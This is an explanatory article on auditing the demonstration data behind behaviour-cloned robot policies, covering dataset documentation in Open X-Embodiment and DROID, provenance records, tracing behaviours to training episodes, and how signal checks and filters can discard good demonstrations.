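# Auditing the demonstration data behind trained agents and tracing learned behaviour to source episodes

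## Behaviour cloning and what it means to trace a behaviour

Behaviour cloning trains robots and other agents by supervised learning on recorded demonstrations. A person steers a robot arm or plays a video game while a computer logs the camera and sensor data and the person's actions at each moment. A neural network then learns to output the recorded action when it receives the matching observation. Researchers call the trained network a policy. Park and Levine (2026) observe in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* that large-scale robot control now relies mainly on this method and its close relatives.

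A policy trained by behaviour cloning learns its behaviour, good and bad, from recorded demonstrations. Auditing the demonstration data means examining where the recordings came from, what they contain, and how often each kind of scene or motion occurs. Tracing a behaviour means working backwards from something the policy does to the recordings responsible for it. "Responsible" can mean several things here, and much of the difficulty is in distinguishing them.

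### States, actions and the loss

An episode, $\xi$, is one complete recording, divided into time steps. Each step pairs a state $s$, the input to the policy (camera images, joint positions, perhaps a written instruction), with an action $a$, the demonstrator's command. Strictly, the state is the full condition of the world and the observation is the part that the sensors capture, but $s$ often stands for both in the literature. A corpus, $\mathcal{D}$, is a collection of $n$ episodes. The policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, where $\theta$ is the network's weights, assigns a probability to each possible action in a given state.

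Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the recorded actions probable. The behaviour-cloning loss is the average negative log-likelihood over all $N$ recorded steps:

$$\mathcal{L}_{bc}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi_i}\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

A step adds about 0.11 to the sum if the policy gives the recorded action a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if the probability is 0.1. Policies that predict a single action without a probability use a regression loss instead, such as the squared distance between the predicted and recorded actions.

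The sum runs over episodes, so each episode contributes a separate term. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), a method for choosing robot training data, builds on this property. Setting one episode's term to zero amounts to deleting the episode, and enlarging the term slightly gives the episode more weight. One can then ask how the trained policy would change.

The formula has no term for task success, which is measured only by running the policy in a real or simulated environment. Each run, or rollout $\tau$, gets a return $R(\tau)$, which Agia and colleagues set to 1 for success and −1 for failure. The policy's performance is the expected return $J(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]$. Although every demonstration in their setting completes the task, some still make the policy worse.

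Training usually happens in two stages. Pretraining uses a large and varied corpus, and fine-tuning then adapts the policy to one robot or a few tasks. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces the growth of the first stage from 130,000 episodes for the early model RT-1 to 970,000 for OpenVLA, an open model trained on a selection of the pooled collection Open X-Embodiment, and to about 10,000 hours of robot data for $\pi_0$. The second stage uses far less data. Agia and colleagues used between 120 and 160 demonstrations for each of their tasks on a physical robot arm. A person can watch 160 episodes, but watching a million is impractical, and an outside auditor may not have access to them because most industrial models train mainly on their makers' own data.

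### Diffusion policies, flow matching and vision-language-action models

A natural way to trace a single action is to study its log-probability, $\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, and the gradient of that log-probability with respect to the weights. These are easy to compute for a policy that chooses among a few buttons, but hard for many current robot policies because of how they generate actions.

A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and turns them into an action by removing noise in steps. During training, the network receives a recorded action mixed with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ and learns to predict the noise, with squared error as the loss. The approach suits demonstrations because people do the same thing in different ways. If half the operators pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a policy that predicts the average drives into it, whereas a diffusion policy can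 produce either route. However, the likelihood of an action is hard to compute, because many sequences of denoising steps can end in the same action and its probability adds up all of them. Agia and colleagues therefore do not differentiate the log-likelihood directly. One common substitute is the denoising loss, which is related to a lower bound on the log-likelihood, but they found that it worked poorly for tracing.

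Flow matching replaces the noise prediction with a velocity. Training blends a recorded action $a$ with random noise $\omega$ to give $x_\eta = \eta a + (1-\eta)\omega$, where $\eta$ runs from 0 to 1, and the network $v_\theta$ learns the direction that leads from the noise to the action. To act, the policy draws fresh noise and follows the velocity to the end in a small number of steps. An exact likelihood does exist in this case:

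$$\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s) = \log p(\omega) - \int_0^1 \mathrm{tr}\!\left(\frac{\partial v_\theta}{\partial x_\eta}\right)d\eta$$

Here $\omega$ is the noise that the flow carries to $a$. Evaluating the formula requires solving a differential equation and computing the trace of a matrix of derivatives along the way. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Policies for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes this as computationally demanding or intractable for online control. *$\pi_\texttt{RL}$* (2025), which covers improving such policies by trial and error, states that the answer is also inaccurate with the few steps that robots use in practice.

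A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a vision-language model, a network pretrained on images and text from the web, that has been further trained to output robot actions. Its input is one or more camera images, an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf", and usually the positions of the robot's joints. Its output is often a chunk, a short run of future actions predicted together, so the "action" that an auditor wants to trace may be a second or so of movement. Whether a VLA has a usable likelihood depends on how it produces actions. OpenVLA outputs them as discrete tokens, as a language model does with text, so the probability of an action is the product of its token probabilities. VLAs that regress a continuous action don't define a distribution over actions, so one has to be added, typically a Gaussian. Kadam and Parsa call flow matching the current default in frontier systems,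 and it produces smooth movements but has a likelihood that is awkward to work with.

### Why a low loss does not guarantee success

The training loss averages over the states that demonstrators visited, but success depends on the states that the policy's own actions lead to. If a gripper closes a centimetre too far left, it nudges the cup, and the next camera image shows a tilted cup that no demonstrator had to deal with. The policy has little basis for choosing well there, so another error becomes more likely. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes much the same mechanism, in which an early error leads to a rarely demonstrated state.

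This is the compounding-error problem. If each step increased a deviation by 10%, the deviation would be about 117 times larger after fifty steps. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially even in systems where disturbances die away by themselves. The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, and the learner has too little data to tell which one it faces. Each expert's corrections stabilise its own system but not the other. A smooth, deterministic policy that copies the demonstrations well therefore destabilises one of the two, and small errors grow with every step. In the paper's simulation of such a system, every learned policy ended up with larger errors than sending no commands at all. For discrete actions, such as chess moves or words, earlier theory shows that errors grow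 at most polynomially.

The theorem describes the worst case and covers only simple policies. Diffusion policies did better in the same simulation, and policies that executed four or eight actions at a time did better still. Simchowitz and colleagues show that plain behaviour cloning limits compounding error if the expert's trajectories spread widely enough over the space around them. Compounding error therefore depends partly on what the corpus contains, although spread is far harder to measure in camera images than to define in a proof.

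Park and Levine looked for cases in simulation where a policy's loss did not predict its success rate, using scripted demonstrations designed to share the statistics of human ones. They trained flow-matching policies on tasks with 10,000 and 30,000 episodes. The loss on held-out episodes kept rising, which would normally suggest overfitting, but the success rate generally held steady or improved. Policies that received a history of past states fitted the data better than policies without one but performed worse. Rescaling the same inputs changed the success rate substantially but left the loss almost the same.

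One tentative explanation they offer for the overfitting result is that an overfitted policy may follow the nearest recorded segment closely, which would keep it near familiar states. They did not test this quantitatively. If it is right, such a policy might be unusually easy to trace, because each of its movements would depend on only a few stretches of data.

The loss still has some value. *WorldToken* (2026) compares prediction error on held-out demonstrations with success in the environment for 50 trained policies, and lower error generally goes with higher success. The exceptions matter most to an auditor, because finding the episodes that lowered prediction error does not establish which episodes made the robot succeed. Agia and colleagues also point out that a rollout has no recorded correct action to compare with, so an auditor cannot compute the usual prediction error on the behaviour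 that needs explaining.

### Three meanings of "came from"

"This behaviour came from that episode" may mean only that the episode was in the training set, which is called membership. Anyone who holds the corpus can check this by looking up the file. *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) formally defines membership for the harder case where the corpus is unavailable. A single step is a member if it belongs to the training data, and an episode is a member if at least a chosen fraction $\rho$ of its steps are members.

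Peng and colleagues tried to infer from a trained policy whether a given episode was in its training data. They fine-tuned VLAs on half the episodes in each of four simulated task suites and held out the other half. One of their tests feeds a recorded observation to the policy and measures how far its action falls from the recorded one, taking a small error as a sign that the policy was trained on that example. They score the test by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training example ranks above a randomly chosen held-out one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On OpenVLA the average AUC was 0.92 for single steps and 1.00, after rounding, for whole episodes. In one suite the single-step AUC was 0.50 before fine-tuning and reached 0.80 after 1,000 training steps. These models trained repeatedly on roughly 200 episodes per suite, and the study did not cover pretraining, where each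 episode is one among perhaps a million. Even a reliable test would show only that an episode was used in training, not that it affected a particular behaviour.

An episode resembles a behaviour when their images or motions look alike. To measure resemblance, one picks a numerical representation of states or actions and a distance between them, then searches for the closest episodes. The search does not depend on how the policy was trained, and it would return close matches even from a corpus that the policy never trained on. Agia and colleagues built a baseline that ranks demonstrations by how similar their states are to those in successful rollouts. In their simulated experiments, it was consistently worse than their own method at picking useful training data, partly because successful and failed rollouts can pass through much the same states.

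Counterfactual dependence is the causal reading: the behaviour would change if the episode had not been there. Let $f$ be a number that describes the behaviour, such as the log-probability of an action or the rate of success. The effect of removing episode $\xi$ is then

$$\Delta(\xi) = f\big(\theta(\mathcal{D}\setminus\{\xi\})\big) - f\big(\theta(\mathcal{D})\big)$$

where $\theta(\mathcal{D})$ stands for the weights that result from training on $\mathcal{D}$. Data attribution, in the strict sense, means estimating this difference. One can measure it by retraining without the episode, or approximate it with influence functions, which estimate the effect of reweighting a training example without retraining. The definition has two awkward features. Training is partly random, so two runs on identical data can already differ, and a small $\Delta$ may be noise. Redundancy also hides causes: if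 ten near-identical episodes teach the same habit, removing any one of them may change nothing, while removing all ten abolishes it.

The three meanings can pick out different episodes, as an invented example shows. A robot arm has learned to put mugs on a shelf, and it pauses for a second above each mug before grasping it. A search for similar moments finds an episode in which the operator hesitated above a mug. The engineers delete that episode and retrain, but the robot still pauses. They then delete twenty episodes of picking up a sponge, in which a sticky gripper had forced the operator to wait, and the pause disappears. From those episodes, the policy had learned a general habit of keeping still when an object fills the wrist camera's view. The sponge episodes caused the pause, even though the mug episode looked much more like it. An episode of closing a drawer was also in the training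 set but had no effect on the pause. Another laboratory might have a recording that matches the pause almost exactly, but this robot never trained on it.

### The two jobs of an audit

Part of an audit takes place before training and examines only the corpus. The auditor checks where the episodes came from, whether the instructions match the videos, which robots and scenes dominate, and what earlier filtering removed. For gameplay video, the auditor also checks the actions, since a separate model often has to infer which buttons the player pressed. The findings apply to any policy later trained on the data, but inspection cannot establish which irregularities will affect a policy. Agia and colleagues found that selecting data by intuitive measures of demonstration quality sometimes produced a worse policy than selecting it at random.

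The other job comes after training, when a robot has dropped a cup or succeeded by an unexpected route and someone wants to know which episodes taught it to do so. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) treats this as a form of policy interpretability that traces success and failure in deployment back to influential demonstrations. Tracing usually requires the policy's weights, the training episodes and a set of rollouts, and its answers are specific to that policy and its training data. When the training episodes are missing, membership tests can help a little. Peng and colleagues suggest them for detecting unauthorised use of a dataset, but the auditor must already have a copy of the episodes being tested.

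## What robot demonstration corpora document about themselves

An audit of a corpus starts with its documentation. Two large public robot collections, Open X-Embodiment and DROID, document in detail the camera images, joint positions and commands the robot received. They include far less information about who made each recording, on what terms, and what happened to it before training.

*Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) describes how 21 institutions combined 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories into a pool of over a million episodes. The pool covers 22 embodiments, from single arms to two-armed robots and quadrupeds, but unevenly. The Franka arm has the most visually distinct scenes, while the xArm and the Google Robot have the most episodes because a few of their datasets are very large. O'Neill and colleagues surveyed the skills and objects in the pool by having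 a language model extract them from the written instructions, so the survey misses any object that no instruction mentions.

### What a stored episode contains

The pool stores its 60 datasets in RLDS (Reinforcement Learning Datasets), a format that represents each dataset as a sequence of episodes and allows for different numbers of cameras, depth sensors and kinds of action. A program can therefore open every dataset the same way, but the fields inside still differ.

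DROID also comes in this format, and its makers publish the full list of fields. *DROID* (2024) describes a collection of 76,000 episodes, or 350 hours, recorded over a year in 564 scenes and 52 buildings. According to DROID's *Exploring the Dataset*, each step in the RLDS version contains:

- three camera images of 320 by 180 pixels, one from the robot's wrist and two from outside
- the measured joint positions, the position and orientation of the robot's hand, and the gripper opening
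- the commands for the joints, hand and gripper, each as a position and as a velocity
- up to three wordings of the instruction
- markers for the first, last and terminal steps, a reward and a discount factor.

In the RLDS version of DROID, which is meant for training, the metadata for a whole episode consist of two file paths. DROID also has a raw version, which is 8.7 terabytes compared with 1.7 for RLDS. It adds full-HD stereo video and a metadata file with entries such as a building ID and a data collector ID. An auditor who suspects that one operator's habits shaped a policy can look up that operator's episodes in the raw files, but the RLDS version has no field for the data collector.

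TensorFlow's *io ai tech*, a catalogue entry for one of the datasets in Open X-Embodiment, lists a file path as the only metadata for each of 3,847 episodes. It gives the dataset's version as 0.1.0 and describes the action as seven numbers without units.

### What the common format leaves open

The stored episodes keep each laboratory's own camera views and commands. To train their RT-X policies, O'Neill and colleagues reduced this material to one camera view per dataset, the instruction, and an action of seven numbers. Six describe the position and rotation of the robot's hand, and the last describes the gripper opening. According to the guide that DeepMind (2023) released with the dataset, the published RT-1-X policy takes no wrist-camera or depth images. Someone browsing the stored files may therefore see a useful close-up that the policy never received.

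O'Neill and colleagues left each action value as an absolute position, a change in position or a velocity, depending on how the original laboratory controlled its robot. Suppose the first value is 0.1, with distances in metres. As an absolute position, it sends the hand to a point 10 cm from the origin along the x axis. As a change, it moves the hand 10 cm from its current position. As a velocity, it moves the hand about 3.3 cm before the next command if the policy runs at three steps per second. The researchers also did not align the coordinate frames, so the x axis may point forwards on one robot and sideways on another.

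They also rescaled each dataset's actions separately before sorting the values into 256 bins. Converting a policy's output back into a movement therefore requires the scale of the right dataset. If the rescaled values run from −1 to 1, bin 192 stands for roughly 0.5, which is 2.5 cm in a dataset whose movements reach 5 cm but 10 cm in one whose movements reach 20 cm. Searching for similar episodes by comparing bin numbers across datasets will return some false matches and miss some true ones.

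Later users have had to work around these gaps. Guruprasad, Sikka and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Vision, Language, & Action Models on Robotic Learning Tasks*, tested models on data from the pool. When they prompted the general-purpose model GPT-4o to predict actions, they supplied the official action statistics where these existed and otherwise the minimum, maximum and mean of each dimension. Such statistics show the scale of each dimension but not what it measures, so values between −0.05 and 0.05 could be small changes in position or slow velocities.

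DROID's documentation is more explicit but inconsistent in one place. A comment beside the main action field lists six joint velocities and a gripper position, but the separate joint-velocity field has seven values. The hand-velocity field has six, so the comment may have the wrong label. An auditor can check by comparing the main action values with the two velocity fields, which the episodes store separately.

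DROID's RLDS release has fields for the text of each instruction, but none for who wrote it or whether they wrote it before the recording or after watching the video. The original RLDS release had only some of the language labels. The DROID team later published a separate file with three descriptions for each of about 75,000 successful episodes. Two policies "trained on DROID" may therefore have learned different instructions for the same movements. This matters for policies such as RT-1-X, which rely only on the text to determine what task to perform.

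### Datasheets and provenance cards

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020) proposes that every dataset come with written answers to a standard set of questions, as an electronic component comes with a datasheet. The questions cover why the makers created the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, and its uses, distribution and maintenance. Gebru and colleagues want people to write the answers by hand, partly to make them think about what they are collecting.

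Hand-written documentation is awkward for a pool of 60 datasets. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) audited 1,858 text datasets and built software that generates a Data Provenance Card, a structured summary of the chosen datasets' sources, creators, licences and contents. Anyone who merges two collections can append one card to the other. The cards describe text, with fields for languages and passage lengths, so a robot version would instead need fields for the embodiment, control scheme and camera calibration.

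| Field | Datasheet | Provenance card | Open X-Embodiment | DROID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection purpose | Reason for creating the dataset, and its funders | Description and task categories | Paper explains the purpose of the pool | Paper explains the purpose |
| Operator | Who collected the data, and their pay | Creators' institutions | Contributing institutions; no operator in io ai tech's episode metadata | Collector ID in the raw files, none in RLDS |
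| Consent | Notice, consent and ways to withdraw it | No field | No field in io ai tech's episode metadata | No field in RLDS |
| Licence | Licence and third-party restrictions | Licence names and links | One notice for all material except software | No field in RLDS |
| Success label | Any label attached to an instance | No field | No field in io ai tech's episode metadata | Reward in RLDS; a "success" folder in the raw files |
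| Processing history | Steps taken, software used, whether raw data survive | Original text sources | Paper describes the conversion; one file path per io ai tech episode | Two file paths per RLDS episode; raw data available |

People may have been asked for consent even if a dataset's documentation doesn't mention it. Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues (2025) accounted for this in *TEDI*, which examined the documentation of 114 datasets containing human voices. They recorded "no" when a document did not mention a practice, and treated it as a lack of information about the dataset. Only a few of the datasets documented consent and privacy. The same caution applies to robot data, because a laboratory may hold signed consent forms that it never mentioned in the release.

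Robot demonstrations can record both the operators, whose movements become the training targets, and anyone else who appears on camera. The DROID project blurred faces in the raw videos before release. According to a notice on its website, the blurring and copying step had missed 20% of the episodes, which the project planned to add within days. The RLDS version was complete, so for a time it contained episodes that outsiders could not inspect in the raw release.

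Gebru and colleagues also include a question about whether people can later withdraw their consent. To honour a withdrawal, the maintainers must be able to find every episode the person recorded. A collector ID like DROID's would let them do this without publishing the operator's name, provided the ID stays with each episode through every conversion.

The copyright notice in DeepMind's guide places all material except software under the Creative Commons Attribution licence, which lets others reuse the work if they give credit. The Open X-Embodiment website includes a request that users cite each dataset they use, and it links to a spreadsheet of citations. Whether a single notice is right for all 60 datasets depends on the terms under which each laboratory first released its recordings.

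Licence information for text datasets is often missing or wrong. Mahari and colleagues found that three widely used websites listed no licence for 69% to 72% of the datasets they examined. After searching by hand for the original terms, they still had none for about 31%. In 16% to 29% of cases, depending on the site, the listed licence was more permissive than the one they found. Contributors had often mistaken the accompanying code's licence for the data's. Pooled robot corpora go through the same kind of repackaging, though these figures do not carry over to them.

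Success labels matter for training as well as for record-keeping. DROID's documentation sets the reward for a demonstration to 1 on its final step. If the loader applies this by default, the reward cannot distinguish a good attempt from a bad one. In the raw data, successful episodes are in a folder named "success", so part of the label is in the file path. Haddadin, Laptev and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Robot Data Factory* that a failed episode can still be high-quality data if the recording captures the cause and outcome of the failure. Without a success label, however, behaviour cloning would imitate the failure.

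Gebru and colleagues state that datasheets are not meant to track provenance or versions, or to serve as proof of what a dataset contains. An auditor tracing a behaviour needs the history of individual episodes, but a datasheet describes the collection as a whole.

### Linking files to the steps that produced them

Ortega, Wiest and colleagues (2026), in *Replicable Simulation-Based Robot Validation through Provenance*, wrote that they knew of no earlier study that had integrated provenance into robot datasets. They use "provenance" strictly, to mean machine-readable links between each file and the inputs, tools and people involved in producing it. They also mention earlier work to make robot datasets easier to find and reuse, particularly in marine robotics, so the gap they identify is narrower than a complete lack of documentation. They consider Open X-Embodiment to have improved access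 and standardised formats, but say people still find it mainly through papers and project pages.

Ortega and colleagues' proposal builds on PROV, a general standard for describing how things came about. PROV has three basic categories: entities (such as files), activities (such as test runs) and agents (such as people, programs or robots). Links between them record, for example, that one file derives from another or that a particular person created a file. The proposal gives each item a permanent web address and stores the links as a graph, which researchers can search with queries such as "list all the input files for this test".

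To try it out, they extended a robot-testing program so that it writes these records automatically. They ran a simulated wheeled robot through 400 configurations on five indoor maps, ten times each. The 4,000 runs produced a graph of 307,127 statements. The robot failed in 290 runs, and 80 of those failures came from eight configurations that started it too close to a wall. Because the graph links every run to its configuration, a reader can separate failures caused by these faulty set-ups from real navigation errors.

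Ortega and colleagues demonstrated their scheme on tests of a finished system, where software generated every scene and log. With human demonstrations, an operator may rearrange the table between attempts, and a student may convert the files two years later with a script that nobody kept. Automatic logging cannot recover steps that happened outside the logging software. Ortega and colleagues also had to invent some of their vocabulary because robotics has no standard one, and they warn that the initial effort may be too great for small groups. Still, the basic scheme would suit human demonstrations well, with the episode as an entity, the conversion as an activity and the operator as an agent.

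### A minimal provenance record

Tracing does not require a full graph. Suppose a robot drops cups from a few centimetres above a shelf instead of setting them down, and an attribution method ranks 40 training episodes as the likely causes. The engineers' options then depend on six pieces of information about each episode.

Engineers tracing a learned behaviour to its source episodes first need a stable identifier for each episode. If the tracing method returns only row numbers in a shuffled training file, they cannot find the original videos or remove the same episodes from the next version of the corpus. DROID's raw files have episode IDs but its RLDS files have only paths, so the DROID team published a lookup file to connect the two. The lookup works only while the paths stay the same.

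The record also needs the source dataset and its version, because "trained on Open X-Embodiment" can refer to very different collections. O'Neill and colleagues described 60 datasets in 2023, while Guruprasad and colleagues counted 72 a year later and used 53 of them. The RT-X policies were trained on 12 datasets covering nine robots, which were all the pool contained at the time of the experiments. DROID's size is also slightly uncertain. The page for its later language labels gives 75,000 as both the total number of successful episodes and 95% of that total. The second description would make the total about 79,000.

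Researchers need source labels to remove one dataset from the training data and measure the effect. O'Neill and colleagues tested their largest policy on a Google Robot, using skills and objects that were missing from that robot's own data but present in Bridge, a dataset recorded with a different arm. The policy succeeded in 75.8% of trials, compared with 42.8% for a version trained without Bridge. This comparison is counterfactual evidence about the whole dataset, but it does not identify which Bridge episodes mattered, and because only one model was trained each way, some of the gap could be chance.

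Suppose the engineers find the 40 cup episodes and see that every operator set the cup down properly. The fault may be in the conversion script. If the script paired each image with the gripper command from a moment later, the policy would have learned to open the gripper too soon. Without the exact version of the script, or the raw recordings to compare with its output, the engineers might blame the operators or delete good demonstrations.

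Filtering decisions are hard to reconstruct because the data they affected is missing. A rule that removes slow episodes might have discarded most of the careful placements, and the remaining files would not show it. The record should therefore list each rejected episode and the rule that excluded it. Guruprasad and colleagues do this for whole datasets. Where several datasets for the same robot matched on every feature they compared, such as the gripper, cameras and action type, they kept the one with the most episodes. A reader who knows this rule can check whether the smaller datasets had something the largest one lacked.

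The mixture weight shows how much a dataset contributed to training, which may be very different from its size. If a dataset has $N$ steps and receives a share $w$ of the $T$ samples drawn during training, and the program samples its steps evenly, each step appears on average

$$k = \frac{wT}{N}$$

times. Take a run of one million samples divided equally between a dataset of 1,000 steps and another of 100,000. Each step in the small dataset appears 500 times, and each step in the large one only five times. The weight also determines what it means to remove an episode. When the engineers delete the 40 cup episodes and retrain, they can keep the dataset's share fixed, so that its other episodes appear more often, or they can reduce the share. The two choices may produce different policies. An engineer who does not know the original weights cannot repeat the original run, let alone make a fair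 comparison with it.

Finally, the record should show when training used each episode. Suppose the robot sets cups down properly with the policy saved after 40,000 training steps but drops them with the one saved after 50,000. Engineers could rule out any episode first sampled after step 50,000 as a cause, but they need a sampling log to identify those episodes. For one million training steps with 256 samples each and eight bytes per identifier, the log would take up about 2 gigabytes, a small fraction of DROID's 1.7 terabytes. A team could instead save the data-loading code and its random seed, if these are enough to reproduce the exact order.

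The makers of a corpus can publish identifiers, version numbers and conversion code once for everyone. Mixture weights, sampling logs and any filters the training team adds are specific to a training run. Two policies trained on the same public corpus therefore need separate records, which an outside auditor has to get from whoever trained each policy.

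## How robot episodes are filtered and weighted

Before training a policy, engineers remove episodes that look faulty and decide how often to sample the rest. Most filters are simple numerical rules about speeds, positions or image quality. Other methods score each episode by how predictable its actions are, or learn a mixture weight for each dataset. All of these methods can also discard good episodes.

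### Signal checks in a 10,000-hour collection

*Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how parts of six robot dataset families were converted into one format and gives the rules used to check them. The collection has 972,324 episodes, or 10,207.57 hours, some of it simulated, in 1,721 batches called repositories. The pipeline first tests for basic faults such as invalid numbers, then applies four checks to each frame, or time step.

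One check looks for sudden jumps. It computes the speed and acceleration of each channel, such as the angle of one joint, and flags values above

$$q_{0.99} + 10\,(q_{0.99} - q_{0.01})$$

where $q_{0.99}$ is the 99th percentile for that channel in the same repository and $q_{0.01}$ is the 1st. If these are 1 and 0 radians per second, the limit is 11, so a hasty movement at 2 radians per second passes easily. The check mostly finds logging faults that make an arm appear to leap. However, the limit depends on what is usual in the repository. If the operators hardly ever turned the wrist, the 99th percentile might be 0.02 and the limit 0.22, and the check would flag a rare but perfectly good twist.

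The extreme-value check applies similar limits to the recorded values themselves. For a joint whose 1st and 99th percentiles are −1 and 1 radians, it accepts anything between −21 and 21 radians, more than three full turns either way. The check catches a single corrupted reading but can miss a whole repository recorded in the wrong units, because the percentiles shift along with the values.

Another check uses forward kinematics, which calculates the position and orientation of a robot's hand from its joint angles and the lengths of its parts. The check flags a frame if the recorded position differs from the calculated one by more than 1 cm, or the orientation by more than 2°. Ye and colleagues warn that a mismatch may come from the robot model or the calibration. If a laboratory fitted fingers 2 cm longer than those in the model, every frame of a sound demonstration could fail.

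The last check compares the direction each joint was told to move with the direction it moved. It allows for a delay of up to 15 frames and flags a frame if fewer than half of the moving joints match their commands. This can expose commands that a conversion script has paired with the wrong moment, and it can also flag an arm that gives way when someone pushes it.

| Check | Hours flagged | Good behaviour at risk |
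|---|---|---|
| Sudden jumps | 27.24 | Rare fast movements of a joint that is usually still |
| Forward kinematics | 92.52 | Sound demonstrations on a robot with an inaccurate model |
| Extreme values | 8.31 | Rare positions far outside a narrow usual range |
| Commands against movement | 8.83 | Yielding to a push |
| All checks, overlaps counted once | 135.12 | |

The flagged frames make up 1.3% of the collection. About three-quarters of them by duration come from InternData-A1, which includes simulated data. RoboMIND lost only 0.11 of its 165.70 hours. The pipeline skips a check when the data it needs are missing, so a low figure may mean that the recordings are clean or that fewer checks ran.

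Ye and colleagues keep the flagged frames in the files and mark them as invalid, which lets users apply different rules later. In training, if a policy predicts chunks of 16 actions, one invalid frame can spoil 16 overlapping examples. A loader that skips the frame and joins its neighbours would train the policy on a jump that no robot made. Ye and colleagues do not claim that their filtering improves policies.

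### Stricter rules and the behaviour they discard

*MachEmbodied-U0* (2026), a report on a robot model from the carmaker Li Auto, describes a harsher approach in which the developers drop an entire episode if it fails any check. One bad reading in a 30-second episode at 30 frames per second means losing all 900 frames, but every remaining episode is continuous.

The developers look for outliers in position, acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. They exempt grippers, which normally snap open and shut. They also compare raw values with human-reviewed physical limits for each dimension, which could catch the unit error that percentile limits miss. Finally, they remove an episode if the commands vary while the recorded state stays frozen. This catches a dead sensor, but it could also discard episodes in which an operator pulls at a stuck drawer or presses a sponge against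 a table. Ye and colleagues' comparison would skip those moments because the joints are not moving.

The Li Auto team started with about 5,700 hours of robot data and 3,920 hours of first-person human recordings, and kept about 4,200 hours in total. They also selected the human recordings by task, so the signal checks account for only part of the reduction.

*Green-VLA* (2026), from the Sber Robotics Center, adds checks on what happens in an episode. The developers remove episodes with missing images, too little movement or a suspicious length. They also score trembling by comparing the recorded velocity $v$ with a smoothed version of it, $\bar{v}$:

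$$\frac{|v - \bar{v}|}{|v| + |\bar{v}|}$$

The score measures shake relative to speed. If a shake adds 1 cm per second to a sweep at 20 cm per second, the score is 1/41, or about 0.02. The same shake during an insertion at 1 cm per second scores 1/3. A strict limit would therefore remove slow, delicate work before fast, careless work. The image-sharpness score has a similar weakness because it treats blurred and plain regions alike, so a bare white table can make a good recording look out of focus.

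For pick-and-place tasks, the developers expect the gripper to go from open to closed to open. An episode in which the gripper never closes has probably failed. But an operator who drops a cup and picks it up again produces the sequence open, closed, open, closed, open. A filter that requires an exact match discards this recovery, which is the kind of example that could help reduce a policy's compounding errors.

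Green-VLA creates extra episodes from its humanoid recordings, expanding 48 hours to 167, by mirroring them and, for tasks that can run backwards, reversing them in time. A reversed recording of picking up a cup becomes one of putting it down, with a new instruction to match. An auditor who traces a placing motion to one of these reversed episodes would find that the operator never placed anything, and would need the processing history to understand why.

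### The zero actions that froze a robot

A fault can pass all these signal checks and still produce an obvious habit. While developing OpenVLA, the team found that a policy trained on Bridge often froze during tests. *OpenVLA* (2024) attributes the freezing to all-zero actions in the data, which tell the arm to stay where it is. The original version of Bridge contained many of these, including one at the first step of every demonstration. The team dropped that first step, which reduced the freezing in most cases.

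In an episode of 40 steps, the bad first action is only 2.5% of the data. Its effect is large, probably because the policy can get stuck in a loop. The first camera image shows a still arm, so the policy outputs no movement. The next image is almost the same, so the policy stays still again. The operators in the recordings always went on to move, but the policy may never reach the states in which it learned to do so.

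RT-2-X, a larger model trained without this filter, often froze too. The OpenVLA team could not retrain it because it was proprietary, so they made it use its second most likely action at every step, which greatly improved its performance. Using the second action only when the first was all zeros worked less well, perhaps because the extra query interrupted the arm's movement. Both models froze after training on the same faulty recordings, but they differ in other ways, so comparing them is not a controlled test of the filter.

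Ye and colleagues' four checks would probably have missed the problem, since zero is an ordinary value and the check that compares commands with movement skips stationary joints. Ranking individual episodes by influence would also have been difficult, because every Bridge demonstration had the same first action and deleting any one would have made almost no difference.

Some pipelines remove idle frames throughout an episode. *Agentic-Teacher* (2026) describes a system that writes programs to control a robot and fine-tunes a VLA on the successful runs. The system first removes steps with almost no movement, which substantially reduces their share of the training data. DROID stores joint velocities for every step, so an engineer can count its idle stretches in the same way. However, hesitation is hard to tell from deliberate waiting. If a filter removes the frames in which an operator holds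 a cup still under a tap, the policy may learn to pull the cup away as soon as it reaches the tap.

*Agentic-Teacher* also screens out runs that have a high flow-matching loss under the existing policy. This can remove corrupted actions, but runs that show a new skill may also have a high loss and be removed.

### Scoring episodes by predictability

Fixed rules need someone to anticipate each fault. Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, developed DemInf, which ranks successful demonstrations of a task without human labels. It uses the mutual information between states and actions, or how much the state reveals about the action:

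$$I(S;A) = H(A) - H(A \mid S)$$

Entropy, $H$, measures unpredictability. The first term rewards a dataset for containing varied actions, and the second penalises it if people act differently in similar states. Data from a robot that never moved would be perfectly predictable, but its mutual information would be zero because the actions would not vary.

DemInf first compresses each state and each short run of actions into a small vector, using two neural networks called variational autoencoders. For each state-action pair, it finds the distance to the $k$-th most similar pair, where a match has to be close in both state and action. It then counts how many other states, $n_s$, lie within that distance when actions are ignored, and how many actions, $n_a$, when states are ignored. Leaving out constants, the pair's score is

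$$-\psi(n_s+1) - \psi(n_a+1)$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, which behaves much like a logarithm. If operators always respond to similar states in the same way, the matches are close and few other points fall inside the radius, so the score is high. If they respond differently, the search has to reach further and takes in more states. An increase in $n_s$ from 20 to 200 lowers the score by about 2.3.

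An episode's score is the average of its step scores. Averaging protects difficult steps from being filtered out. In good demonstrations of fitting a nut onto a peg, scores were lowest around the grasp because it is hard to predict exactly when the gripper should close. A filter that removed individual low-scoring steps might have deleted the grasps.

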